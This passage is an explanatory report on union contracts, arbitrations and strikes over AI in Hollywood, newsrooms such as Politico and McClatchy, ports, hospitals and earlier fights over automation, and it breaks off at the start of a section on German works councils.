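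The agreement sets no higher figure, however. Labor arbitrators generally compensate for losses rather than punish, so to win more than $5,000 over a $5,000 part, the union would need to show that the harm exceeded that amount.

### What the studios promised

Accounts of the deal differ on the central commitment. TheWrap's analysis reported that the studios will not use a synthetic performer where a union actor could play the part, unless the synthetic brings significant additional value. The union's own statement, quoted in Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026), is softer, saying that producers "do not intend to use a synthetic" in such a role without that value. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* gives the same softer wording for the memorandum of understanding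 on synthetic performers, and the agents' digest matches it.

The softer wording could matter in a dispute. A studio that does not intend to use synthetic performers in 2026 could change its mind in 2028 and argue that it never promised anything about 2028.

The union would have a good answer, judging by the agents' digest. The producers commit to the statement of intention as one of several "additional protections". They also "must demonstrate" the added value, and the union may arbitrate a violation of "any of the foregoing". These terms would have very little effect if the statement were only a prediction, and arbitrators usually prefer a reading that gives every term some effect. Most likely, a studio can change its mind about synthetic performers but has to justify each one. The agreement therefore falls well short of a ban, which TheWrap considered impossible for any union to win.

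### Uncertainty as a deterrent

Crabtree-Ireland defends the vague test by saying that companies are also unsure how it will work, and "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent". A producer who uses a synthetic performer risks losing in arbitration and has to fit about a month of talks into a schedule that already includes actors, crew and rented stages.

The argument is plausible for small parts, because few producers would accept a month's delay and a legal risk to save one day's wages. It is weaker for a studio that plans to use synthetic performers in many films, because the studio could accept one arbitration to find out what the test means. A favorable decision would make the later films much less risky. Some critics inside the union expect this and think the test is too vague to hold, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026).

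A fixed payment would also have had drawbacks for actors. Any studio could have paid to use a synthetic performer without giving a reason, and even if the payment equaled an actor's wage, the studio would still have saved on travel, sets and shooting days. Under the 2026 rule a studio needs a reason, but the union cannot predict how much it will recover if the reason is bad.

Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer who chairs the entertainment practice at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the procedure lets the two sides work out the rules on real projects and make them more concrete in the next contract. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report of a studio giving notice under the rule or of an arbitration, but the rule had been in force for only five months, and a studio and the union could have settled a case privately.

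### The vote and the four-year term

The union and the studios negotiated from February 9 to March 15, paused while the studios talked to the writers, and reached a deal on May 2, according to TheWrap and AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) described the talks as free of drama, with no serious prospect of a strike.

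Members ratified the agreement on June 4 with 91.42 percent in favor, but only 19.25 percent returned a ballot (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). So about 17.6 percent of eligible members voted yes. The low turnout could mean that most members were content, or that many get too little film and television work to care. The vote doesn't clearly show support for the AI terms, because members voted on a package that also included 3 percent annual raises and a long-awaited merger of two pension plans.

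The studios proposed the agreement's fourth year, and the union accepted it only after the studios made it worthwhile for members, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), an article in the union's magazine. The agreement runs to June 30, 2030, and RedShark News notes that the union cannot strike over AI before then.

A four-year term is long for rules about AI, since the 2023 definition of a studio-made replica needed extending within three years. If a similar gap opens before 2030, the union will have to rely on arbitrators to fill it or persuade the studios to reopen the contract.

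Voice actors in television animation now have a new four-year contract that incorporates the AI improvements from the live-action agreement and keeps some rules specific to animation, according to Lang (2026) in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*. Members ratified it in late October, along with a separate agreement for animation on basic cable, as Ray (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*.

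## Enforcing AI clauses in newsrooms

An arbitrator has ruled on a newsroom's AI rules, though none appears to have ruled on Hollywood's yet. The case concerned Politico, which covers US politics and policy, and its sister publication E&E News. Their journalists belong to the PEN Guild, part of the NewsGuild, a union of American journalists. The union won, but the agreement that ended both disputed AI products came 21 months after the first breach.

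### The Politico clause and the two products

The PEN Guild formed in 2021 and ratified its first contract with Politico in 2024. According to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract requires Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces an AI tool that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

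The notice requirement is weaker than it sounds, because after 60 days and good-faith talks, the company could probably launch a tool that the union opposed. The oversight requirement applies for as long as the tool is in use, and holding talks would not exempt the company from it.

In 2024, Politico used AI to publish live summaries of the Democratic National Convention in August and the vice presidential debate that fall. The summaries ran near the top of the homepage without a human editor. One used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook forbids, and the union alleged that Politico quietly removed errors without following its usual correction procedure (Roush, 2025, *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*).

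The other product was Report Builder, which Politico developed with the company Capitol AI and launched in March 2025. Subscribers to Politico's paid policy service could use it to generate a 500-word report from Politico's archive, with a headline and citations to articles by named journalists. No editor checked the reports. The union found one that treated *Roe v. Wade* as current law, although the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022, and others that made up lobbying causes for groups that did not exist.

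The union filed its first grievances in August 2024 and later dated the whole dispute to that month. Report Builder was not yet on the market then, so the union must have added its complaint about that product afterwards.

### "Outside the newsroom"

The arbitrator held a hearing on July 11, 2025. Nieman Lab obtained the transcript, and *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) summarized its report. Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, conceded that some of Report Builder's output did not "reflect reality". But Schatz argued that newsroom standards did not apply because the tool sat "outside the newsroom", since product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. Schatz would not have published the output as an article "because it's not an article", according to testimony quoted by MediaPost.

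The argument for this is reasonable. A union contract covers the work of the people in the bargaining unit, and a company sells many things that its journalists have no part in. Decisions about product design normally belong to management, as the Supreme Court said in *First National Maintenance*. If subscribers use a search tool to query an archive, it is not obvious that the reporters who wrote the archived articles should control the tool's design.

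If Politico's argument were right, any publisher could avoid a newsroom AI clause by assigning the project to its engineers. Politico also argued that the contract did not apply because there was no editorial review, even though the contract required human oversight.

The arbitrator ruled for the union on both products. According to TokenRing (2025), a weak source that appears to quote the award directly, the arbitrator found it hard to imagine "a more literal example of newsgathering" than capturing a live feed to summarize and publish it. That refutes the argument as it applies to the live summaries, which did what a reporter covering a speech does. It fits Report Builder less well because that tool worked from old articles.

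According to the findings on Report Builder that the NewsGuild published, the tool's reports cited journalists' bylined work and contained "glaring errors" that would not have met newsroom standards. Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quotes the arbitrator calling some of the material "erroneous and even absurd". The arbitrator seems to have cared more about what Politico was publishing under its name than about which department had built the tool.

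The arbitrator also wrote in the award that AI is better than human journalists if the goal is speed, but that AI "as used in these instances" cannot yet match them on accuracy and accountability. The qualification matters because the evidence concerned two products that ran without editors in 2024 and 2025. A publisher with a better tool and an editor checking it would be in a much stronger position.

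Amos Laor, the lawyer for the PEN Guild's parent union in Washington, argued that accuracy, though not an obvious labor issue, is one for journalists because their reputations and relationships with readers depend on it. Whether Politico could have been forced to bargain over accuracy is debatable, but it had already signed a contract that covered it.

### The remedy and the delay

The arbitrator issued the award on November 26, 2025. The union's accounts describe findings that Politico broke the contract, but they mention no order to close the products or pay anyone. Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief told staff in a statement that they respected the decision and that the company had to "adapt quickly" to AI. Ponsford (2025) printed the full statement in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*.

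After the union won the arbitration, the two sides spent months negotiating a remedy. In May 2026, Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to bring back the live summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

An arbitrator can put a fired employee back in the position they were in before. In August 2026, an arbitrator ordered *The Washington Post* to reinstate the columnist Karen Attiah with back pay (Fortune, 2026). The *Post* had fired her over social media posts about the death of the activist Charlie Kirk, without the "good and sufficient cause" its contract required. Politico's journalists had lost a chance to bargain and some control over their publication's standards. Those losses are hard to value, so their award mostly gave the union a strong position in the talks that followed.

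Politico could presumably have kept Report Builder by bargaining over it and having an editor review each report. But subscribers were paying for reports on demand, and checking each one would have made them slower and more expensive.

The table measures the delay from the opening of the Democratic convention on August 19, 2024, and from the launch of Report Builder in March 2025.

| Stage | Live summaries | Report Builder |
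|---|---|---|
| Hearing, July 11, 2025 | 326 days | About 4 months |
| Award, November 26, 2025 | 464 days | About 8 months |
| Settlement, May 22, 2026 | 641 days | About 14 months |

More than a quarter of the 641 days came after the union won. The Attiah case, which had nothing to do with AI, took 266 days to reach a hearing and less than a year in total. So a long wait for a hearing seems normal in newsroom arbitration, and the novelty of AI may not have added much delay.

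The live summaries covered two events that were over long before the hearing, so the award could only prevent a repeat. Report Builder was the more serious case because Politico was apparently still offering the tool when it agreed to shut it down, six months after the arbitrator found the company in breach.

### McClatchy's content scaling agent

A larger dispute began in early 2026 at McClatchy, which owns about 30 daily newspapers, including the *Miami Herald*, *The Sacramento Bee* and *The Kansas City Star*. The hedge fund Chatham Asset Management bought the company out of bankruptcy in 2020. McClatchy's "content scaling agent" turns published stories into new ones using Anthropic's AI model, Claude.

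An editor pastes in links to one or more McClatchy articles and chooses up to five target audiences. The tool then writes a new version of 200 to 1,500 words, a bulleted summary, a video script, or an explainer designed to rank well on Google, according to TheWrap's *'More Stories, More Inventory'*. It cut a nearly 1,100-word *Herald* story about a supermarket chain's weighing scales to 212 words. Eric Nelson, then McClatchy's vice president of local news, told staff in March, "we need more stories and we need more inventory."

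Unlike Politico, McClatchy requires a person to review each piece before publication. In April, the *Bee* used an AI tool to rework its reporting on several women's accusations of sexual assault against the politician Eric Swalwell. Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reported that one sentence mixed up different accusers' experiences. The original story's reporters had reviewed the new version and missed the mistake. The paper removed the line without publishing a correction. Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, said that the article was factual and that an editor had found the attribution of one statement unclear.

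The episode suggests that an oversight clause like Politico's would catch some errors but not all. Such a clause also creates work for reporters, who have to check AI-written accounts of stories they have already finished.

### Who controls the byline

McClatchy put different credits on the AI versions at different papers. The table, based on Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) and TheWrap, shows the credits used in spring 2026.

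| Newspaper | Reporters' rights | Credit on an AI version |
|---|---|---|
| *Centre Daily Times*, Pennsylvania | No union | "Reporting by" the reporter, "produced with AI assistance" |
| *Miami Herald* | Contract gives reporters control over bylines | "Produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter |
| *The Sacramento Bee* | Contract lets reporters withhold bylines in advance | "Edited by" an editor, "produced with AI assistance" |

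The contracts probably explain the differences. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, told the March meeting that if reporters had no contractual right to remove their names, "we're going to use their name." Having a union was not enough to keep a reporter's name off the page, however. The Miami label made it clearer that AI had written the text, but it still named the reporter.

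The *Bee*'s journalists got a result within two weeks. They learned of the tool on March 20, after the paper asked some of them to work on the tool's output. A week later, 31 of the union's 35 members told management they were withholding their bylines, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. On April 1, the executive editor, Chris Fusco, met union leaders and confirmed that the paper would not put reporters' names on the tool's stories.

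This took five days, compared with 464 for the Politico award, because the reporters could use the right themselves without first proving that the company had done something wrong. They also had leverage because McClatchy wanted to use their names. Nelson said the names showed "authority" to Google, whose search changes had greatly reduced publishers' traffic.

But the clause protects only the journalist's name. "We have every right to use their work," Vetter said at the same meeting, and the company continued to publish AI versions of the *Bee*'s stories. Reporters at the *Idaho Statesman* worried that withholding their bylines would hurt them, because managers track each journalist's page views.

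In February 2026, McClatchy replaced a generic AI credit at the *Centre Daily Times*, then non-union, with reporters' names. In late April, a few of the paper's journalists read that colleagues elsewhere were refusing the practice, and within two weeks all seven of the paper's journalists had signed union cards, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*. Their agreement in August gave them the right to withhold bylines from AI-assisted stories without penalty.

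### Grievances and a strike

Many NewsGuild contracts at McClatchy papers require notice, usually 30 days, before the company introduces new technology. In April 2026, unions at the *Herald*, the *Bee*, the *Star*, the *Statesman* and four newspapers in Washington State filed grievances over the content scaling agent. By early December, none appeared to have produced a published award or settlement, and McClatchy had meanwhile expanded its use of AI.

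The contracts that TheWrap describes apply to "major technological change", and McClatchy could argue that this change was minor. It has published automated stories since 2021, and executives compared the tool to the writing aid Grammarly. The unions could point out that Nelson also told staff that journalists who defied it would "fall behind", which suggests a major change.

An arbitrator who finds that McClatchy skipped 30 days' notice might order the company only to give the notice and negotiate, after which it could keep using the tool. The Politico union had a much stronger claim because its contract also regulated how the company used AI after launch.

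The old contract at the four Washington papers had expired almost a year before the strike in May, and the duty to arbitrate new disputes generally ends with the contract. Unless the two sides had extended it, McClatchy may have been able to refuse arbitration over a tool it introduced in 2026.

Those papers and the *Statesman* were bargaining jointly for new terms. TheWrap reported that McClatchy had wanted the right to publish AI stories without human involvement and to create AI impersonations of reporters. By early April, the company had provisionally agreed to a clause that banned such impersonations and required human involvement when AI content relied substantially on a reporter's work.

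The unions then filed unfair labor practice charges accusing McClatchy of sending people without real authority to the talks and failing to answer a request for information (West, 2026, *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations*). On May 26, the journalists struck for a day over the alleged violations. An employer may permanently replace workers who strike for better pay but not those who strike over unfair labor practices, so the stated reason gave the journalists some protection, provided the charges were sound.

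McClatchy and the unions settled before any reported ruling on the charges. Members ratified a three-year contract at the end of June, according to KNKX's *Pacific Northwest newspapers secure contract with McClatchy* (2026). The contract bars the company from using AI to replace staff, cut their pay or hours, or do union members' work without their direct control, according to Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026). McClatchy also may not discipline journalists for a chatbot's mistakes.

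These AI terms probably came more from the year of bargaining before the strike than from the strike itself. In May, Kristine Sherred, who chairs the Washington union, said that the talks were deadlocked over wages and that the unions had already made progress on AI.

A contract was still a big improvement on McClatchy's published policy. Bryan Clark, an opinion writer at the *Statesman* and a union officer, had complained to Columbia Journalism Review that "they can change it anytime they like." In April 2026, McClatchy removed its public AI guidelines from the *Herald*'s website.

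### Layoffs and the no-replacement clause

On September 10, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionized workers at 17 publications, about 40 percent of the NewsGuild's members at the company, according to The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). The *Statesman* lost ten of its 22 union members, including Clark, about ten weeks after ratifying a contract that banned replacement by AI.

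The unions have to show that AI took over the work, because the clause does not ban layoffs. The *Bee*'s contract says AI may not "directly" cause layoffs, and Ariane Lange, the union's vice chair there, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future* that the word leaves a lot of wiggle room. The Idaho and Washington wording is stricter. Clark said the union would go to arbitration quickly if McClatchy tried to fill the gaps with AI.

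The evidence on McClatchy's motive for the layoffs is mixed. A person close to the company's executives told *The New York Times* that AI was not the reason. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that McClatchy also told the Idaho union that it was not laying people off because it was unable to pay wages. That answer may have been partly tactical, since an employer that says in bargaining that it cannot pay usually has to let the union see its finances.

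At a staff meeting on November 6, McClatchy executives presented "Project Catalyst", a plan to reorganize the company around AI. Keierleber (2026) obtained audio of the meeting for *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. Paid digital subscribers had fallen 17 percent in a year and unique visitors 39 percent. Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, said AI agents would take "repeated tasks off of humans" and that the plan would provide cash to keep the business afloat.

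A union could cite these remarks in arbitration, but it would still have to show that AI now performs a particular task its members used to do. McClatchy is also launching four websites with AI-generated articles on crime, the coastal South, the outdoors and college sports. If union members never worked on these sites, the no-replacement clause may not cover them. The "outside the newsroom" argument failed at Politico for a product that drew on the journalists' own articles, but it would be stronger for a site that does not.

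The layoffs also make the contracts harder to enforce. Somebody in the newsroom has to notice a breach, and the *Statesman* now has about half as many union members to do so.

### Arbitration and the labor board

Politico's union did not need the NLRB, whose board lacked a quorum at the time of both the hearing and the award. The agency's staff could still investigate charges and its judges could still hear cases, but an employer's appeal could go undecided indefinitely.

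The NLRB is available to many more workers, though. An employee without a contract can file a charge for free, and the agency's staff investigate it. A union usually has to pay half of an arbitrator's fee and present its own case. The NLRB also handles conduct before a contract exists, such as the bad-faith bargaining alleged in Washington and Idaho. An arbitrator would have no clause to enforce in those cases. When a dispute depends on what an existing contract means, the NLRB often waits for the arbitrator.

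An NLRB decision guides how the agency treats other employers until a later board overturns it, but an arbitration award binds only the two parties. The NewsGuild called the Politico award an important precedent, but another arbitrator can disagree with it, and McClatchy's contracts are worded differently.

Enforcement is particularly difficult at McClatchy, which sets AI policy centrally but whose journalists belong to several regional unions that cannot bargain as a single group. Grievances over the same tool could go to separate arbitrators, who might reach different results. Thirteen of the chain's papers have no union, according to Mills Rodrigo. Those papers could keep using the tool even if every grievance succeeded.

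Neither dispute directly involves the companies that supplied the technology. Anthropic signed no contract with McClatchy's journalists, so an arbitrator could limit how the *Bee* uses Claude but could not order Anthropic to do anything. The Politico award does not stop Capitol AI from selling a similar report generator to another publisher. In December 2023, Politico's owner, Axel Springer, licensed its journalism to OpenAI for use in ChatGPT, and the published accounts of the award and settlement mention no limit on that deal.

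## AI clauses in other industries

Unions bargained over machines long before AI, and many contracts still refer only to "technology" in general. Lisa Kresge, a researcher at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, has inventoried technology clauses from more than 500 union contracts. She told the newsletter Technically that recent agreements deal more closely with how particular systems are used on the job.

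The clauses range from a promise to tell the union about a new policy to an outright ban. The table orders them by how much freedom they leave the employer. The three college examples come from a toolkit that the teachers' union AFT (2026) compiled for its local branches.

| Type of clause | Wording | Workers | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The university "agrees to notify and will discuss with the Union" AI policies that affect working conditions | Postdoctoral researchers at Brown University | Adopt the policy after the discussion |
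| Consultation | A committee will "make formal recommendations" on AI in teaching and grading | Heartland faculty | Reject the recommendations |
| Human review | AI will complement professional judgment "with human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate" | Kaiser Permanente health workers | Argue that review is not appropriate in a given case |
| No layoffs | No layoffs "as a direct result of utilizing new or existing GenAI tools" | Union-represented staff at Eastern Illinois University | Lay people off for other reasons, or leave posts empty when people quit |
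| Ban | "no fully-automated terminals developed" | East and Gulf Coast dockworkers | Use machines that keep a person involved |

The wording can make a clause stronger or weaker. The University of Michigan's contract with its librarians and curators provides stronger human control than Kaiser's, because it leaves the use of AI in their work to their professional judgment. The Eastern Illinois clause, like the one in *The Sacramento Bee*'s contract, covers only layoffs that AI causes directly.

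A clause can also limit AI without mentioning it. The City University of New York's contract requires the teacher of every course to hold an instructional staff title. An AI system cannot hold one, so the university could not put a chatbot in charge of a course, however good chatbots become.

### How common the clauses are

Kresge's inventory collects examples, so it cannot show what share of contracts have each type of clause. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) describes the survey with the best available figures, which covered 1,634 union members in early 2025. About 38 percent said their contract had at least one clause on electronic monitoring or automated management. Clauses requiring notice were the most common, and those giving workers access to the data were the least common.

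These figures measure what members believe about their contracts. More than 40 percent did not know what theirs contained, so the true share could be much higher. The survey did not ask about generative AI, layoffs or bans.

Members who reported such a clause were more likely to say they understood the tracking tools and had meaningful input into how their employer used technology. After adjusting for demographics, sector and union, the gaps on a five-point scale were 0.55 points for understanding and 0.75 for input, according to the appendix that Equitable Growth published. The clauses may have caused some of this difference. But members who follow union business closely probably know more about both the contract and the tools, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

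### The dockworkers' ban on full automation

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX) bargains for the shipping lines and terminal operators. In June 2024 the ILA halted talks on a new contract. According to Steel Market Update (2024), the union said two USMX members were breaching the existing contract by using automatic gates to process trucks without union labor.

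In October the dockworkers struck for three days, their first coastwide strike since 1977. They returned to work after the employers agreed to raise top pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years, but the truce depended on resolving the dispute over automation by January 15, 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The two sides reached a deal a week before the deadline. FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* puts the number of workers covered at 24,000, though other reports range from 20,000 to 45,000.

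USMX's *Master Contract*, which runs to September 30, 2030, bans terminals and container-handling equipment that are "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. Any other new technology has to go through a procedure, unless both sides agree that the change is minor:

1. **Notice.** The terminal operator writes to the union before buying anything. The letter must explain what the technology does, how it affects safety and productivity, and how many people will work with it.
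2. **Local talks.** The operator and the local union have 120 days to agree. The operator may demonstrate the equipment for about 30 days during this time.
3. **Joint committee.** If they fail, a committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to resolve what is left.
4. **Arbitration.** Any remaining issues go to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator must issue a binding award within 30 days of the end of the hearing.

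An employer that keeps to the timetable can therefore get a decision in about seven months, plus the length of the hearing. The union can delay a machine and bargain over its staffing, but it has no permanent veto apart from the outright bans.

The rule against buying first may help the union more than the notice itself, because a port operator that has already paid for cranes will fight much harder to use them than one that hasn't. Journalists at Politico and McClatchy, by contrast, were arguing about tools their employers had already built.

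The remedies are also unusual. If an outside auditor finds that an operator broke the rules, the operator pays $10,000 a day into the local fund for dockworkers' bonuses. That is $3.65 million a year, or roughly what 32 full-time dockworkers earn at the current top rate of $54 an hour. An operator could still save money by paying the fine if its system replaced many more workers than that. But if the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labor despite the contract's no-strike clause, and a shutdown would cost the terminal much more than $10,000 a day.

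The contract is more permissive about the cranes that stack containers in the storage yard. Some of these cranes already move along part of their path with no human input. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, workers lift and place containers by video feed, so one person can handle several cranes, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The contract still allows remote operation of new yard cranes, but it requires one operator for each crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Cranes already in use keep their present staffing.

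Both sides could therefore claim success. Harold Daggett, the union's president, told members they had won "full protection against automation", according to the ILA's *International Longshoremen's Association and United States Maritime Alliance Officially Sign Historic Six-Year* (2025). Fortune reported that the contract gave ports more leeway to modernize. Daggett's description is more accurate for workers' pay and current jobs than for the yards. According to SupplyChainBrain's *USMX*, the employers had argued that most ports have no spare land and can grow only by stacking containers more densely. The contract explicitly accepts denser stacking as an aim.

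The union lost the first public test of the contract. Virginia International Terminals, a USMX member, installed automated yard cranes in Norfolk without consulting the ILA. In August 2025 the union sued the Virginia Port Authority, the state body that oversees the port, and asked for an order to stop it from interfering with the contract. The authority replied that it had no obligation to recognize the contract because the terminal company was the dockworkers' employer. A judge dismissed the case but acknowledged that the company had violated the contract by installing the cranes without consultation, according to FreightWaves' *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* and World Port Development (2026).

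The union could presumably still file a grievance against the terminal company. But the case suggests a weakness in any contract clause on technology, because the organization that plans or finances a machine may not have signed the contract.

### Kaiser Permanente and the meaning of "inception"

The dockworkers' procedure begins after an employer has chosen a machine. Health workers at Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit insurer and hospital operator, tried to get involved earlier, while managers were still deciding which problems to solve with AI.

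Kaiser has more than 240,000 employees, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of them. The company and its unions have had a formal partnership since 1997. For the 2025 contract they set up a group on AI with 17 representatives from each side, which met for more than 150 hours between May and August. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes the talks from direct observation, though management did not let the researchers into its private meetings.

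The researchers are not entirely independent. Thomas Kochan, an MIT professor, suggested creating the group, and its members later drew on a framework he presented for involving workers. Kaiser and the unions could also comment on a draft of the study. Even so, the study is frank about what the agreement lacks.

The hardest argument was over whether workers should be involved from the "inception" of a new technology. The unions took this to mean helping to define the problem and compare possible solutions. Some managers thought workers could realistically be involved only from the planning of the rollout, because purchasing decisions were confidential, technical and spread across many regions. One manager warned that a promise to involve workers "at inception" would lead to many grievances, since nobody could say exactly when a project began.

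The manager had a point, because an arbitrator can easily tell whether a company sent a letter 60 days before a launch, but not whether it consulted workers early enough about an idea. The vagueness is a problem for the unions too. The agreed text, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), says that employee input will be part of the technology's life cycle, which "may include" identifying problems and designing solutions, but it does not mention inception.

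The agreement gives workers two ways to give input on AI. A national task force, with five members from each side, discusses AI projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets. Kaiser's roughly 3,500 existing teams of frontline staff and managers will also suggest uses for AI in their own departments. The task force can only make recommendations, so managers can still buy a system that its union members oppose.

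The unions also asked for a list of the AI tools Kaiser already uses, and managers repeatedly answered that compiling one might not be feasible. Under the agreement, the task force "may" discuss hiring, performance evaluation and discipline. Kaiser's firmest duty is to inform the union about new AI for monitoring productivity or performance, but only "per local practice". Kochan and colleagues conclude that the agreement's opening statement of values "does not establish clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails".

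However, Kaiser's workers needed such guardrails less than most because an older agreement on employment and income security already protects them against layoffs caused by technological change. This may explain why the group spent so little time on job losses. Another employer that copied only the AI text would leave out the stronger protection.

The AI terms survived a bitter pay dispute. The unions struck for five days in October 2025, and one of them struck again for four weeks in early 2026, or five by Kaiser's count. Kaiser then ended national bargaining and moved the talks to local unions, whose members had ratified 52 agreements by April 2026, according to Kaiser Permanente (2026). Each includes the AI terms as an addendum.

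The change may have made some terms easier to enforce. OFNHP (2026), a union in the Alliance, told members that it could file grievances over terms that had moved into its local contract. But the right to file a grievance adds little when a clause promises only discussion. As of early December 2026, the task force did not appear to have published any recommendations.

### Employers who say AI is too new

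Kaiser's managers agreed to talk, but many employers do not. Crystal Braunwarth, who co-chairs the AI committee of the British Columbia Federation of Labour, said employers in the province were "just flat out refusing to bargain AI language" because the technology was moving too fast. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) reports that unions got this answer when bargaining for dockworkers, health workers and teachers.

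The faculty union at the British Columbia Institute of Technology made three modest proposals: to add AI to the contract's existing clause on technological change, to set up a joint committee, and to require the institute to disclose AI surveillance and have a person review any hiring or disciplinary decision made by AI. Chris Hudson, a vice-president of the institute, said the pace of change made it impractical to agree on contract language. The union dropped the proposals to avoid delaying a settlement, and the two sides ratified a contract without them in May.

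Hudson's objection is reasonable for a clause that regulates a particular tool, which could be obsolete before the contract expires. It is much less convincing against a committee or a duty to disclose, which work the same way whatever the tool is. Braunwarth's union, which represents film technicians, has definitions of AI from 2023 and a right to be consulted before a company deploys a tool. Braunwarth says the language "holds up" but needs a revamp.

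On August 17, 2026, an Ontario arbitration board rejected a clause that would have required hospitals to give notice whenever they expected to use AI. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union, which represents 14,000 workers at 57 hospitals, had proposed it. Ontario hospital workers may not strike, so the province uses interest arbitration, in which arbitrators write the terms of a new contract instead of interpreting an old one. The board considered the existing article on technological change broad enough to cover AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

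The union did not get the clause, but if a hospital later claims that an AI system falls outside the old article, the union can quote the board in response. The union still has no right to be told about AI that doesn't meet the article's definition of a technological change.

Even where US law requires an employer to bargain, talks can last for years. The union at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, with about 150 members, had been negotiating its first contract since December 2023 when it struck for 24 hours on April 8, 2026. The issues included AI, layoffs, pay and protection against unfair dismissal.

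The union wanted its members to be able to decline an AI tool without punishment if they believed in good faith that it would introduce errors, slow their work or break the company's ethical rules. A ProPublica spokesperson told Poynter (2026) that it was "too soon to know exactly how AI will affect our work". Yet ProPublica had published its own AI principles the month before. The union filed an unfair labor practice charge, and its negotiators said they had never been able to bargain over the policy. The company said it had shown them the principles first and that they had offered no meaningful edits.

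An employer that can write an AI policy presumably knows enough about AI to negotiate over one. If it objects to negotiating, the more likely reason is that a contract would stop it from changing the policy on its own.

### Earlier bargains over machines

Several older agreements have lasted long enough to show how such bargains work out over time. In August 1942, members of the American Federation of Musicians stopped making records because jukeboxes and radio stations were using recordings in place of live musicians. The union held out even after President Roosevelt asked it to end the strike. The record company Decca settled in 1943, and RCA Victor and Columbia followed in November 1944.

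The record companies agreed to pay a union fund a royalty on each record sold, and the fund hired musicians to play free concerts. In return, the musicians went back to the studios without any limit on how often stations and jukeboxes could play their records. In 1947 Congress outlawed funds run solely by unions, and after the union's second recording ban in 1948 the companies paid into one with an independent trustee. The fund survived, but most of the radio orchestras disappeared. The agreement gave musicians a share of the income from the new technology but did not guarantee a set number of jobs.

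East Coast dockworkers made a similar bargain in 1960, when shipping containers began to replace loose cargo loaded by hand. An arbitration board ordered shipping lines to pay up to $1 a ton on containers that ILA members had not packed or unpacked. Either side could ask for a new rate if containers destroyed more or fewer jobs than expected. The 2024 contract still includes this first royalty, with the same top rate of $1 a ton. Prices have risen more than tenfold since 1960, so that rate has lost about nine-tenths of its value. The union made up some of the loss by winning further royalties in the 1970s and later.

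The West Coast dockworkers, who have a separate union, made a different deal in the same year. They gave up rules that limited the weight of each load and set the size of work gangs. In return, the employers promised not to lay off fully registered workers because of new machines, and paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages.

Rapid growth in trade helped the employers keep the promise, and the workforce could shrink as people retired. The agreement did nothing for casual workers or for people the ports never hired. By 1971 containers had spread so far that the dockworkers struck for 134 days. The West Coast contract still covered about 22,000 people in 2022, who handled far more cargo than their predecessors had.

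The West Coast union later allowed more automation than the East Coast union, and Labor Notes reports that the only fully autonomous cranes in American ports are on the West Coast. In the 2023 contract talks, the union had limited success offsetting those earlier concessions, according to S&P Global. It won a set number of mechanics for automated terminals but did not get all the extra staffing its Southern California branches wanted.

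Even so, the Journal of Commerce (2026) reported in May that union pressure had slowed automation at Los Angeles and Long Beach to a "snail's pace." Terminal operators need construction approval from the ports, and people at the ports told the journal that an operator must now have the union's support when it seeks approval. The dockworkers have used local politics to regain some of the control over automation that they gave up in their contract.

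## Works councils and the legal right to be consulted

In Germany and France, employees can have a say over AI at work even if no union has won a contract clause about it. Statutes give rights to a body that employees elect, whether or not they belong to a union. This body is the works council (*Betriebsrat*) in Germany and the social and economic committee (*comité social et économique*) in France. The US duty to bargain, by contrast, applies only where workers have a union.

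The French committee can only delay a new tool, because the employer must wait for its opinion but may then ignore it. A German works council can refuse consent to some tools, and the employer then needs a ruling from a neutral board to go ahead.

### Consent in Germany

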